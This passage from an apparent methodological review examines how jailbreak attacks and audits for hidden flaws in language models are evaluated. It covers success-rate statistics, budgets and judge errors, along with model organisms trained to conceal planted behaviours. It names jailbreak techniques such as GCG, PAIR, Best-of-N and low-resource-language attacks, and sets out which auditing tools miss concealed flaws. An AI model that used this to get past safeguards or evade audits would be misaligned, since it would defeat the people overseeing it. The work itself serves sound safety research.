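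For frontier models, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* provides results from mid-2026. Attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies did better. A single persuasive prompt, with no adaptation, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. (These are shares of attempts, not of goals.)

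The success rate on Fable 5.1 was thus 18 times the rate on Fable 5, although both models come from the same developer and Fable 5.1 has the higher version number. The strongest attack also differed between models. So the success rate on an old model is not a reliable upper bound for the rate on a new one, and the ranking of attacks may not carry over either. However, these models all come from one developer, and there is little evidence about how older attacks perform on other current frontier models.

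Including an old model can still be useful. It allows a direct comparison with earlier papers, and if an attack fails even there, the implementation may be faulty. But it is a mistake to test only old models and report the result as a success rate against language models in general.

### Audits on planted flaws

Researchers have to test an audit on models whose flaws they already know, which usually means model organisms. The flaws they plant in these models may be easier to find than real ones. Auditors can often discover the flaw in a newly trained organism just by asking the model about it.

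Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to vary this difficulty. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to have each of 14 behaviours, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents describing it. To train the models not to confess, they used an automated attacker to draw out confessions, then rewrote the replies to remove the admissions. The milder version of this training used only the rewritten replies as examples to imitate, while the stronger version also penalised the original confessions. With four combinations of training for each behaviour, this gave 56 models.

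For each model and each set of tools, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 16 investigations. Every agent could chat with the target, and most also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many snippets of text, and the target continues them outside any conversation | 58.0% |
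| Scaffolded user sampling | The helper sets up many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The helper writes the opening words of many replies, and the target has to finish them | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | The agent has to write each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent can read 50 conversations produced by a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
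| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the target's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

The success rates behind these averages differed greatly between the four groups of models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its success rate on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. On a benchmark made only of document-trained models, the same tool would have had a success rate of about 85%.

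The ranking of tools also changed. On models trained on conversations and strongly trained against confession, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. According to the paper, text completion resembles the format of the training documents, which may be why it worked so well on the models trained on them. A real flaw would not necessarily come from documents that describe it.

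Difficulty also varied with the behaviour. Chat alone reliably identified flattery, because the model flatters in ordinary conversation. In one of the easier groups, chat alone identified hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs, compared with 15 of 16 for scaffolded text completion. Petri transcripts raised successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for deference to users, but lowered them from 60 to 37 for excessive concern about animal welfare. An auditor could make Petri look helpful or harmful by choosing which of these two behaviours to test.

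#### Good evidence that does not help the auditor

AuditBench also found a *tool-to-agent gap*: some tools produced useful evidence without improving the agent's success rate. One reason was that agents often didn't use a tool they had. Agents given text completion without a helper never used it in two thirds of runs. Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Agents also sometimes misunderstood good evidence. The Petri summaries for one model described its planted behaviour, steadily growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

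A paper that measures only whether a tool's output contains a clue may overstate what an auditor would achieve with the tool. What the auditor achieves depends on the combination of tool, auditor and target, and a more capable auditing agent might come closer to what the measurement suggests.

#### Models that disclose their own flaws

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measured how much an audit's success depends on the target disclosing its flaw. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. The bias was strong enough to use in 163 versions. For each of these, they measured how often the model's written reasoning explicitly relied on the bias when it gave a biased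 answer. An auditing agent then tried to identify the bias by chatting with the model, and a judge scored the agent's description from 1 to 5.

Audits did best on models whose reasoning mentioned the bias (the correlation between the two measures was 0.79). A high score on such models is therefore weak evidence of how well an audit would do on a model whose reasoning doesn't mention the bias.

The correlation is weaker evidence than a sample of 163 models would usually provide. All the models came from one base model, and each had one of only three biases. The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest, so the correlation could largely reflect differences between the three biases. The auditor also started with ten of the model's answers to questions where the bias was present, which is more help than an auditor would normally have.

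Model organisms can also be unrealistically difficult to audit. Wang and colleagues re-examined a set of small models that other researchers had trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. The training had damaged the models' general abilities, and some gave no explanation when asked about a decision. A model that could still hold a normal conversation would have given an auditor more evidence. Among the medical models, race-biased models with better medical accuracy mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning, but in gender-biased models with better chat quality, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words revealed less about the bias. The success rate on model organisms could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural flaws.

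Audits by people raise the same questions. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an *auditing game* that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. That is encouraging, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. More importantly, all four teams examined the same model, so even a hundred teams would not have shown how well people find other flaws. In a different game, chat access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

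### When most models are sound

A set of target models needs a realistic proportion of flawed models as well as realistic flaws, because that proportion affects how many of an audit's flags are right. Suppose an audit has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 500 of 1,000 models are flawed, it correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 50, so 89% of its flags are right. If only 10 are flawed, it correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 99, so about 7% of its flags are right.

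Such an audit could still be useful, because it would narrow 1,000 models to 107 for closer inspection and miss only two flawed ones. But a developer who assumed every flagged model was flawed would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. If the flaws were also subtle, so that sensitivity fell to 30%, only 3 of the 102 flagged models would be flawed.

A study that selects cases and controls separately cannot measure the share of flags that are correct because, as *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out, the researchers do not know the size of the population the cases came from. A paper that tests an audit on 50 flawed and 50 sound models should therefore report sensitivity and specificity, and can use them to calculate that share for several assumed prevalences. Nobody knows how many deployed models have a serious hidden flaw, and the number surely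 depends on the kind of flaw.

### Assembling a better set of targets

A team can choose target models that range from easy to hard to attack and report which model each result came from, though no choice of targets can represent every future model.

An audit's target models should include some with flaws that are obvious in ordinary use and some with flaws that appear only in particular circumstances. The team should plant these flaws by more than one training method. It should also grade their difficulty without using the method it is evaluating, because otherwise "hard" would just mean that the method missed the flaw. To grade difficulty, it could use AuditBench's chat-only success rate or the rate at which a model mentions its flaw unprompted.

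A technique from Wang and colleagues could also help. They average the parameters of the trained organism with those of the original model, which weakens the planted behaviour and restores other abilities. In one organism, a mixture with 80% of the weight on the trained version showed the bias about as often as the trained version alone, but at 60% or below the bias became too weak to count. They use the technique to make organisms more realistic, but varying the weights could also produce a series of models with progressively weaker flaws.

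An attack should be tested on models ranging from a well-studied older one to current ones with strong safeguards. Maple and colleagues show how to select models by a rule rather than by preference. They ranked eligible open-weight models by downloads over the previous month, split them into two groups at 31 billion parameters, and took at most one model per developer from each group. The most downloaded models may not be representative in other ways, and the rule excluded closed models, but another team could apply it and check the selection. The paper should also give exact model versions and testing dates, since Gringras found that only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave evaluation dates.

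#### Sound models that could fool the audit

An unmodified base model is a useful control but an easy one. A harder control is a model trained the same way on harmless material, or one with a conspicuous but innocent habit. If the audit also flags these harder controls, it may be detecting recent training or general oddness instead of flaws.

In AuditBench, models under honesty steering often admitted to misconduct that the researchers had not planted, and agents pursued these false leads. Because every model in the benchmark was flawed, the false leads could only lower the agents' success rate. In a real audit of a sound model, they could lead to a false accusation.

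#### Keeping some targets back

Usher-Smith and colleagues advise medical researchers to develop a test on one group of patients and evaluate it on another. A red team should likewise set aside some models and not test on them until the method is final. If the team adjusts an attack until it works on five models and then reports the success rate on those five, the rate partly measures how well the team tuned the attack to them.

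Models used to develop attacks can easily end up among the targets, even when a rule forbids it. Maple and colleagues barred any model they had used to generate or tune attacks from being a target, but later discovered that one target, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, had been used for both purposes. They kept it, disclosed the overlap and warned that the model might look more vulnerable than it was. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the AuditBench models for developing tools, but their results appear to include those models. Their figures for animal welfare, one of the six behaviours used in development, cover 64 runs, with 16 on each of the four models that have that behaviour.

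Holding back whole behaviours and model families for testing is safer than holding back individual models. If the team developed its audit on one model that flatters users, a second one trained in nearly the same way is hardly a new case.

#### Results for each level of difficulty

An overall average is hard to interpret without the separate results for each group, or *stratum*. If a paper reports 90% on blatant flaws and 30% on subtle ones, a reader who expects mostly subtle flaws can work out the 42% for themselves. STARD, the checklist for diagnostic studies, similarly asks authors to describe how severe the disease was among their participants. (Reporting strata helps only if the team publishes all of them, including those where the method did badly.)

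Small strata produce uncertain results. If an audit finds nine of ten blatant flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it finds three of ten subtle ones, the interval is 7% to 65%. Repeating the audit on the same models gives a better estimate for those models, but it does not add new examples of flaws. A team that has only twenty models might do better to divide them into two strata than into five.

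#### The shortage of natural flaws

Very few models have a known, naturally occurring flaw. A developer who discovers a serious flaw will usually try to fix it, and nobody can put an undiscovered flaw into a test set, so researchers may have little choice but to plant flaws themselves.

Medicine has the same difficulty with rare conditions. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe a study of hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss was so rare that the researchers felt they had to recruit children with and without it separately, although they knew that this design risks spectrum bias and cannot directly estimate predictive values. Rarity can justify such a design, but its results apply only to cases like those in the study.

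Red teams are in a harder position, because the children had real hearing loss, while the flaws in these target models are planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws may leave a narrow, recognisable trace, whereas a flaw that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Adding more models with flaws planted the same way would not settle whether this makes planted flaws easier to find. Planting flaws by several methods would at least show whether an audit depends on one method's traces, as scaffolded text completion seems to.

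A test set of planted flaws can also include some natural ones. AuditBench did not remove its base model's own quirks, and an agent might report one of these instead of the planted behaviour. Under the benchmark's rules, such a report counts as a failure. If researchers confirmed some of these quirks by other means, they could compare them with the planted cases, and even five or six could reveal a large discrepancy between the two.

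The objection is much weaker for attacks, because a team can test whether a jailbreak works on a current model without planting anything. If access, cost or terms of service prevent the team from testing the best-protected models, the paper should name those models and limit its claim to the ones the team tested.

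## Counting the attempts

Even with well-chosen target models, a team can raise or lower its success rate by changing what it counts and how many tries it allows. Suppose a team runs its method four times on each of 50 goals. A *run* is one complete use of the method on one goal, ending in success or failure. The 200 runs take 800 conversations and 4,000 attempts. Sixty runs succeed, and together they achieve 40 of the 50 goals. The work takes 100 hours of staff time and costs $2,000.

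| Unit | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 40 of 50, or 80% | How many goals the method achieves with four runs at each |
| Runs | 60 of 200, or 30% | How often a single run succeeds |
| Conversations | 60 of 800, or 7.5% | How often a single conversation succeeds |
| Attempts | 60 of 4,000, or 1.5% | How often a single prompt gets a harmful response |
| Staff time | 2.5 hours per goal achieved | How much labour an attacker needs |
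| Money | $50 per goal achieved | How much an attacker has to spend |

All six figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "80%" may think it is the chance that a single run succeeds. The most useful unit for counting attempts depends on the method. Some attacks begin a conversation with a few turns of harmless questions that prepare for the harmful one, and counting those turns as failed attempts would make the attack look less effective than it is.

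Papers often leave the unit unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of attack success rate (ASR) were frequently ambiguous and that the released code often omitted the calculation. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of many prompts works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best prompt. If three prompts each work on a different third of the goals, the "Top-1" rate is 100% by the first definition and 33% by the second.

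### The repeated-attempt formula

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, two in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *K* in a row fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The method achieves the goal unless every attempt fails, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If each of 90 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.99^90, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%.

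| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb for small *p*, the chance reaches one half after about 0.7/*p* attempts and 95% after about 3/*p*.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same. Neither assumption holds for an adaptive attack, where the chance of success may rise as the attacker learns about the model, or fall once the attacker has used their best ideas. The formula is also useless for a model set to always pick its most probable next word, because repeating a prompt gives practically the same answer.

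Repeated answers to one prompt can be misleading even when the model varies them. *Best-of-N jailbreaking* makes random changes to a request, such as capitalizing letters, and keeps trying new versions until one works. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) analyses an attacker who collects several answers to each version. If the model nearly always refuses one version, asking again with it will probably fail too. The chance that every answer fails is therefore at least as high as the formula predicts from the average success rate, and usually higher.

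A similar problem arises when a team averages over goals. Suppose half the goals have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have no chance at all. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts a 98% ASR after 392 attempts. The real ASR would be 50%, because the method would achieve nearly all the possible goals and none of the impossible ones. Whenever goals differ in difficulty, putting the average chance into the formula overstates the many-attempt ASR.

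Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), using data from Best-of-N attacks on several frontier models of the time. The attacks covered 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. On each individual request, success rose as the formula predicts. The average over requests rose much more slowly for most models, because some requests had only a tiny chance of success per attempt. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where the attack eventually succeeded on every request and the average rose faster.

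### 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison in which the number of responses differed greatly between methods. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had introduced Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that keeps the wording of a request and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's internal parameters to construct a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

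For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG refined its string over 500 steps and then got a single response. A goal with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so much of the gap could come from the number of responses alone. GCG might still be the worse attack, but these two figures aren't enough to show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a more suitable comparison would also allow GCG 392 responses, by trying 392 of the strings it produced during those steps.

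#### Whether the settings mattered

They then tested whether changing the settings had helped. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, and also tried two settings with more randomness than the original paper had used. On Llama 2 13B Chat, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly every setting except the most random ones. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

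An invented example with ten goals shows how this can happen. Under a setting with little randomness, two goals always succeed and eight never do. Under a more random setting, the two easy goals succeed 80% of the time and the eight hard ones 5% of the time. In both cases, a single response succeeds 20% of the time on average. But with 49 responses per goal, the ASR is still 20% under the first setting and about 94% under the second, because a goal with a 5% chance per response will usually succeed at least once in 49 tries.

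The gain on this model therefore came from combining randomness with repeated sampling. The settings mostly did not make the model more likely to comply on any one try. For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the success rate of single responses also rose noticeably with randomness.

#### Asking without a jailbreak

Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, allowing about 50 tries per goal, against a baseline that sent each unmodified request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, they reported success rates of 31% for the baseline and 88% for the best jailbreak, with most of the others below 60%. In the third part of the reanalysis, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each under a very random setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

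The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so the small difference between them means little. The 0.83 may also overestimate real harm. Very random settings produce more nonsense, and a judge has 50 chances per goal to accept some of it by mistake. Many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. But the jailbreaks were tested on those easy requests too, so the same experiment casts doubt on how much of their success came from the jailbreaks themselves.

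### Matching the budgets

Giving each method the same number of responses from the target model would fix the most obvious problem. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, did this for 11 published attacks, with a limit of 100 responses per goal. They counted every response separately, even if one request returned several. They chose to limit responses because every attack has to query the target, anyone can count the queries, and providers restrict them through rate limits and account suspensions.

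Attacks that need the same number of responses from the target can still require very different amounts of work. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the most successful attack, ReNeLLM, achieved 98.7% of goals on average across five models and needed only 3.9 responses per goal. But it uses a second AI model to rewrite each request, sometimes many times, before sending anything to the target. The researchers therefore report calls to that second model separately. None of the attacks that relied on a second model needed both the fewest responses and the fewest calls at every level of success.

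GCG is a more extreme case. It needs one final response, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that preparing for it takes 256,000 forward passes through a model for each goal, plus 500 backward passes to calculate gradients. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, report that the final response accounts for less than 0.01% of GCG's computation. They stopped the preparation earlier and used the computation saved to generate more responses, which raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points across several attacks and four open-weight models, for the same total computation. A new method that beats GCG at its default settings may therefore do so because those settings divide the computation poorly.

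Computation has drawbacks as a budget too. Outsiders can only estimate it for closed models, and it ignores work done before the experiment. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that an attack that looked up ready-made jailbreaks in a table would appear to need no computation. In He and colleagues' experiment, a single handwritten template from an attack called CodeAttack achieved 62% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B with one response per goal. Counting responses or computation leaves out the time people spent devising that template. For attacks by human experts, hours of work are probably the most natural budget, and a paper should report how experienced the experts were.

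The best attack strategy also depends on how the budget is measured. If the budget counts responses, *Escaping Alignment* finds that Best-of-N attackers should use each altered prompt only once. If it counts computation, attackers can save some by reusing a prompt, because the model has already processed it. In one fitted example, where processing a prompt takes as much computation as generating one response, the best number of responses per prompt is about four.

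Methods also differ in how they use a larger budget. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tested five attacks that work through conversation. They first used each attack's original settings, with up to 50 interactions per goal, and then allowed at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. These are the ASRs on GPT-5:

| Attack | Up to 50 interactions | Up to 10 interactions |
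|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% |

The table shows how much each attack relied on a large budget, but it cannot be used to rank the attacks because each was still scored by its own judge. Chain of Attack, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lost roughly half their successes, while Crescendo lost none. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. A smaller budget should not help an attack, so the increase is probably variation between runs.

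When researchers can't match every resource, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate. A team can compare how many goals each method achieves with 50 responses, or how many responses each needs to achieve half the goals. If neither the budget nor the success rate matches, the comparison is usually meaningless unless one method is better in every respect.

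#### Stopping at the first success

Most attacks stop making attempts at a goal once one succeeds. This saves money but distorts the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose half the goals in a set have a 50% chance of success per attempt, the other half have a 1% chance, and each goal gets at most 100 attempts. An easy goal gets two attempts on average and a hard one about 63, so the hard goals account for nearly all the attempts. Only about 2.5% of all attempts succeed, although the average chance of success on a first attempt is 25.5%.

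Recording which attempt first succeeded on each goal avoids this problem. He and colleagues also report the average number of responses used, counting 100 for a goal that never succeeds. That average depends on the limit, so a paper has to state the limit along with the average.

### Success against attempts

ASR depends on the budget, and two methods can change rank as the budget grows. In He and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called TAP, which uses a second model to refine its prompts, achieved 60.5% of goals within five responses, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 responses, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The inventors of either method could have chosen a budget at which theirs won. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also reports a ranking that reversed when search settings changed.

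The full curve would show which method is better for an attacker with five tries and which is better for an attacker with 100. It would also show whether a method was still producing new successes when the experiment ended.

A team can get the whole curve from one experiment if it saves every result. Suppose it collects 100 independent responses for a goal and two of them succeed. A random selection of ten of those responses would have a 19% chance of including at least one success, so 19% is the estimate for ten attempts. The team can repeat this calculation for every number of attempts up to 100 and average the results over goals.

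Going beyond the number of attempts actually made requires a model of how difficulty varies. A naive approach is to put each goal's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula. But a goal that failed 100 times then has an estimated chance of zero forever, even if its real chance is one in 500. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From the ASR after *n* attempts, they estimate the ASR after a larger number *N* as

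1 − (1 − ASR after *n*) × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

The exponent α, estimated from the number of successes on each goal, describes how quickly the share of goals without a successful attack falls as attempts increase. If that share is 30% after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, it will be about 12% after 1,000, so the predicted ASR is 88%.

They tested the method on three attacks, two target models and two judges. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per goal, were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the naive approach. The largest error was about six points. However, the method assumes that every goal has some chance of success, so it predicts an ASR of nearly 100% given enough attempts. If a target model will never comply with certain requests, predictions far beyond the tested range will be too high.

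#### The baseline to beat

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any new jailbreak with a many-attempt ASR be required to beat plain resampling, or sending the unmodified request the same number of times. Without this baseline, nobody can separate the jailbreak's effect from that of the extra attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also recommends keeping the target model's settings the same. If the attack gets five responses per goal, the team should test the unmodified request with both one attempt and five. It should also publish the results for each goal so readers can see which ones needed the jailbreak.

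Best-of-N is a stronger baseline because its random changes add variety with almost no extra computation. With 100 responses per goal, it achieved an average of 81.3% of goals across He and colleagues' five target models. It beat six of the seven attacks that used a second AI model to write or refine prompts. But those attacks are sometimes worth the added complexity. On GPT-4o, TAP achieved 85.0% of goals, while Best-of-N achieved only 54.5%.

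Zhang and colleagues found something similar in conversational attacks. X-Teaming plans a set of different strategies in advance, whereas Crescendo uses one strategy and relies on chance to vary each conversation. When both used the same procedures for refining prompts and deciding when to restart, they reached similar success rates after enough runs, but Crescendo reached them sooner.

### The persistent attacker

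Feng and colleagues would object to calling a large number of attempts a flaw. A real attacker can automate thousands of attempts and may need only one to work, so an ASR based on one attempt understates the danger. By this argument, 392 responses per goal is a realistic test.

The many-attempt rate is often the right measure of a model's exposure to attack, but the number of attempts has to match what the attacker can do. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can query it indefinitely, but someone using a commercial service may lose their account after a few dozen suspicious requests. This is why He and colleagues consider unlimited access unrealistic. A developer that suspends accounts after 20 such requests would learn more from the ASR at 20 attempts than at 1,000, unless attackers can easily open new accounts.

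The attacker must also recognise a success. A person with 392 sets of instructions, only one of which works, may not know which to follow. Generation Exploitation used a scoring model to choose a response. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the judge instead made only a modest difference. But the scoring model and the judge had the same kind of training on similar data, so a real attacker might choose less well.

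The many-attempt rate is still not a fair way to compare methods. Suppose a new jailbreak achieves 89% of goals in 392 responses, and the unmodified requests achieve 85% in the same number. The developer can correctly conclude from the 89% that the model is badly exposed to persistent attackers. But blocking the new jailbreak would barely help, because nearly all of the exposure comes from asking repeatedly. Comparing the 89% with 31% for a method that had one response would have wrongly suggested that blocking the jailbreak would help a lot.

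### Goals as a sample

More attempts on the same goals don't add new cases, just as repeated audits of the same models don't. To claim that a method would work on other requests of the same kind, the team has to treat its goals as a sample of those requests.

Suppose a method achieves 25 of 50 goals. The observed rate is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 36% to 64%. The exact interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 35.5%, the lowest true rate at which 25 or more successes would still have a 2.5% probability, to 64.5%, the highest at which 25 or fewer would. With 75 successes in 150 goals, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues calculate an interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Narrowing it to five points on either side would take about 385 goals.

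If the team collected 100 responses per goal and half of the 5,000 responses succeeded, treating each response as a separate case would give an interval of 48.6% to 51.4%. This interval would be far too narrow because responses to the same goal tend to succeed or fail together. The team should calculate the interval from one result per goal, or use a method that accounts for the grouping.

Similar goals also carry less information than independent ones, as in Kaur's correction for near-paraphrased prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* uses 50 AdvBench goals that earlier researchers had selected to remove duplicates and near-duplicates. Even so, three are about hacking into government databases, three are about making bombs or other explosives, and four ask for fake news stories. By the same correction, 50 goals in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, would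 carry only as much information as about 17 independent goals.

Comparing two methods goal by goal can give a clearer answer than comparing their separate intervals. Suppose one method achieves 25 of 50 goals and another achieves 32. If the second achieves everything the first does plus seven more, a difference this one-sided would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the methods were equally good. If instead the second achieves 17 goals that the first misses and misses 10 that the first achieves, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 25% of the time. The two ASRs are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each goal to tell the cases apart.

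Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found papers that used as few as 40 or 50 goals, often without explaining how the researchers had chosen them. They also give a reasonable defence of small test sets. Attacks such as GCG need a lot of computing power to run on every goal, and larger requirements would exclude researchers who have little of it. A small set can also be enough when the effect is large. If a method achieves all 50 goals, the exact confidence interval runs from 93% to 100%, which is ample evidence that the method usually works on goals of that kind. Fifty goals are much less useful for showing that one method is ten percentage points better than another. Smaller selections also create work for later researchers, who have to rerun older methods whenever they use different goals. A team that can run only 50 should choose them by a stated rule and publish the list, so that others can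 test their methods on the same goals.

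## Checking the reported successes

Even with suitable goals and a fair number of attempts, an ASR can be wrong because some of the counted successes may not be real. A response can contain none of the usual refusal phrases and still tell the attacker nothing useful. The judge can mistake a refusal for help. Or the model may fully answer a request that was harmless.

### Eight attacks and three judges

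*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) tested eight published attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, and scored the results with three judges. The simplest judge was keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second was a classifier that the inventors of Generation Exploitation had trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was Qwen3 30B, a general-purpose language model given StrongREJECT's scoring instructions.

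Alexandra Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT in 2024 to deal with "empty jailbreaks", in which a model stops refusing but gives no real help. Their instructions ask the judge whether the response refuses, and then how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. If *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* are the marks for specificity and convincingness, the score is

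(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0 and a response with top marks scores 1. The October study counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which required at least seven of the ten available marks. Souly and colleagues used a different model as their judge, so their accuracy checks do not show how accurate Qwen3 is.

These are the average ASRs over the three target models, with 50 AdvBench requests per model:

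| Attack | How it works | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | Translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and the answers back into English | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | A second model revises the prompt after each reply | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | The target model itself rephrases the request | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
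| DeepInception | Hides the request in a many-layered science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | Adds a computed string of characters | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | Breeds prompts with a genetic algorithm | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | Argues for the request, using five persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | Puts 20 examples of answered harmful questions before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
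| None | Sends the request unchanged | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource-language attack ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, Vicuna returned a garbled version of the request. Keyword matching counts this response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

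Qwen3 was not the strictest judge for every attack. It accepted 37.3% for DeepInception, where the classifier found no successes. The two judges may define success differently, or one of them may misjudge stories. The study had no independent labels for individual responses, so it can't show which judge was right. The judges also did not always score the same response. When an attack produced several responses, keyword matching counted a success if any of them passed, the classifier scored one picked by a separate model, and Qwen3 scored them all and the highest score was used. Some of the differences between columns therefore come from how the responses were selected.

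Two follow-up experiments give more reasons for caution. On Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge, rewriting achieved 64% of goals and DeepInception 32%. The researchers then gave DeepInception five responses per goal instead of one, and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. (Having fewer starting points may have hurt rewriting as much as having fewer attempts.)

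They also sent each request to Llama 2 a hundred times with no attack. None of the judges had found a success when each request was sent only once. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3. One researcher read the responses informally and estimated it at about 42%. More than half of the successes found by keyword matching were therefore probably false. Some were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

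### How judge errors change the success rate

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the judge's sensitivity, and FPR (the false positive rate) one minus its specificity. Real successes make up α of all responses, and the judge accepts a share TPR of them. Failures make up 1 − α, and it accepts a share FPR of those. As Chouldechova and colleagues set out, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

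expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) is 5% and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The expected reported ASR is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, nearly three times the true rate. About two thirds of the counted successes are false.

Solving the equation for α gives a way to correct the reported rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

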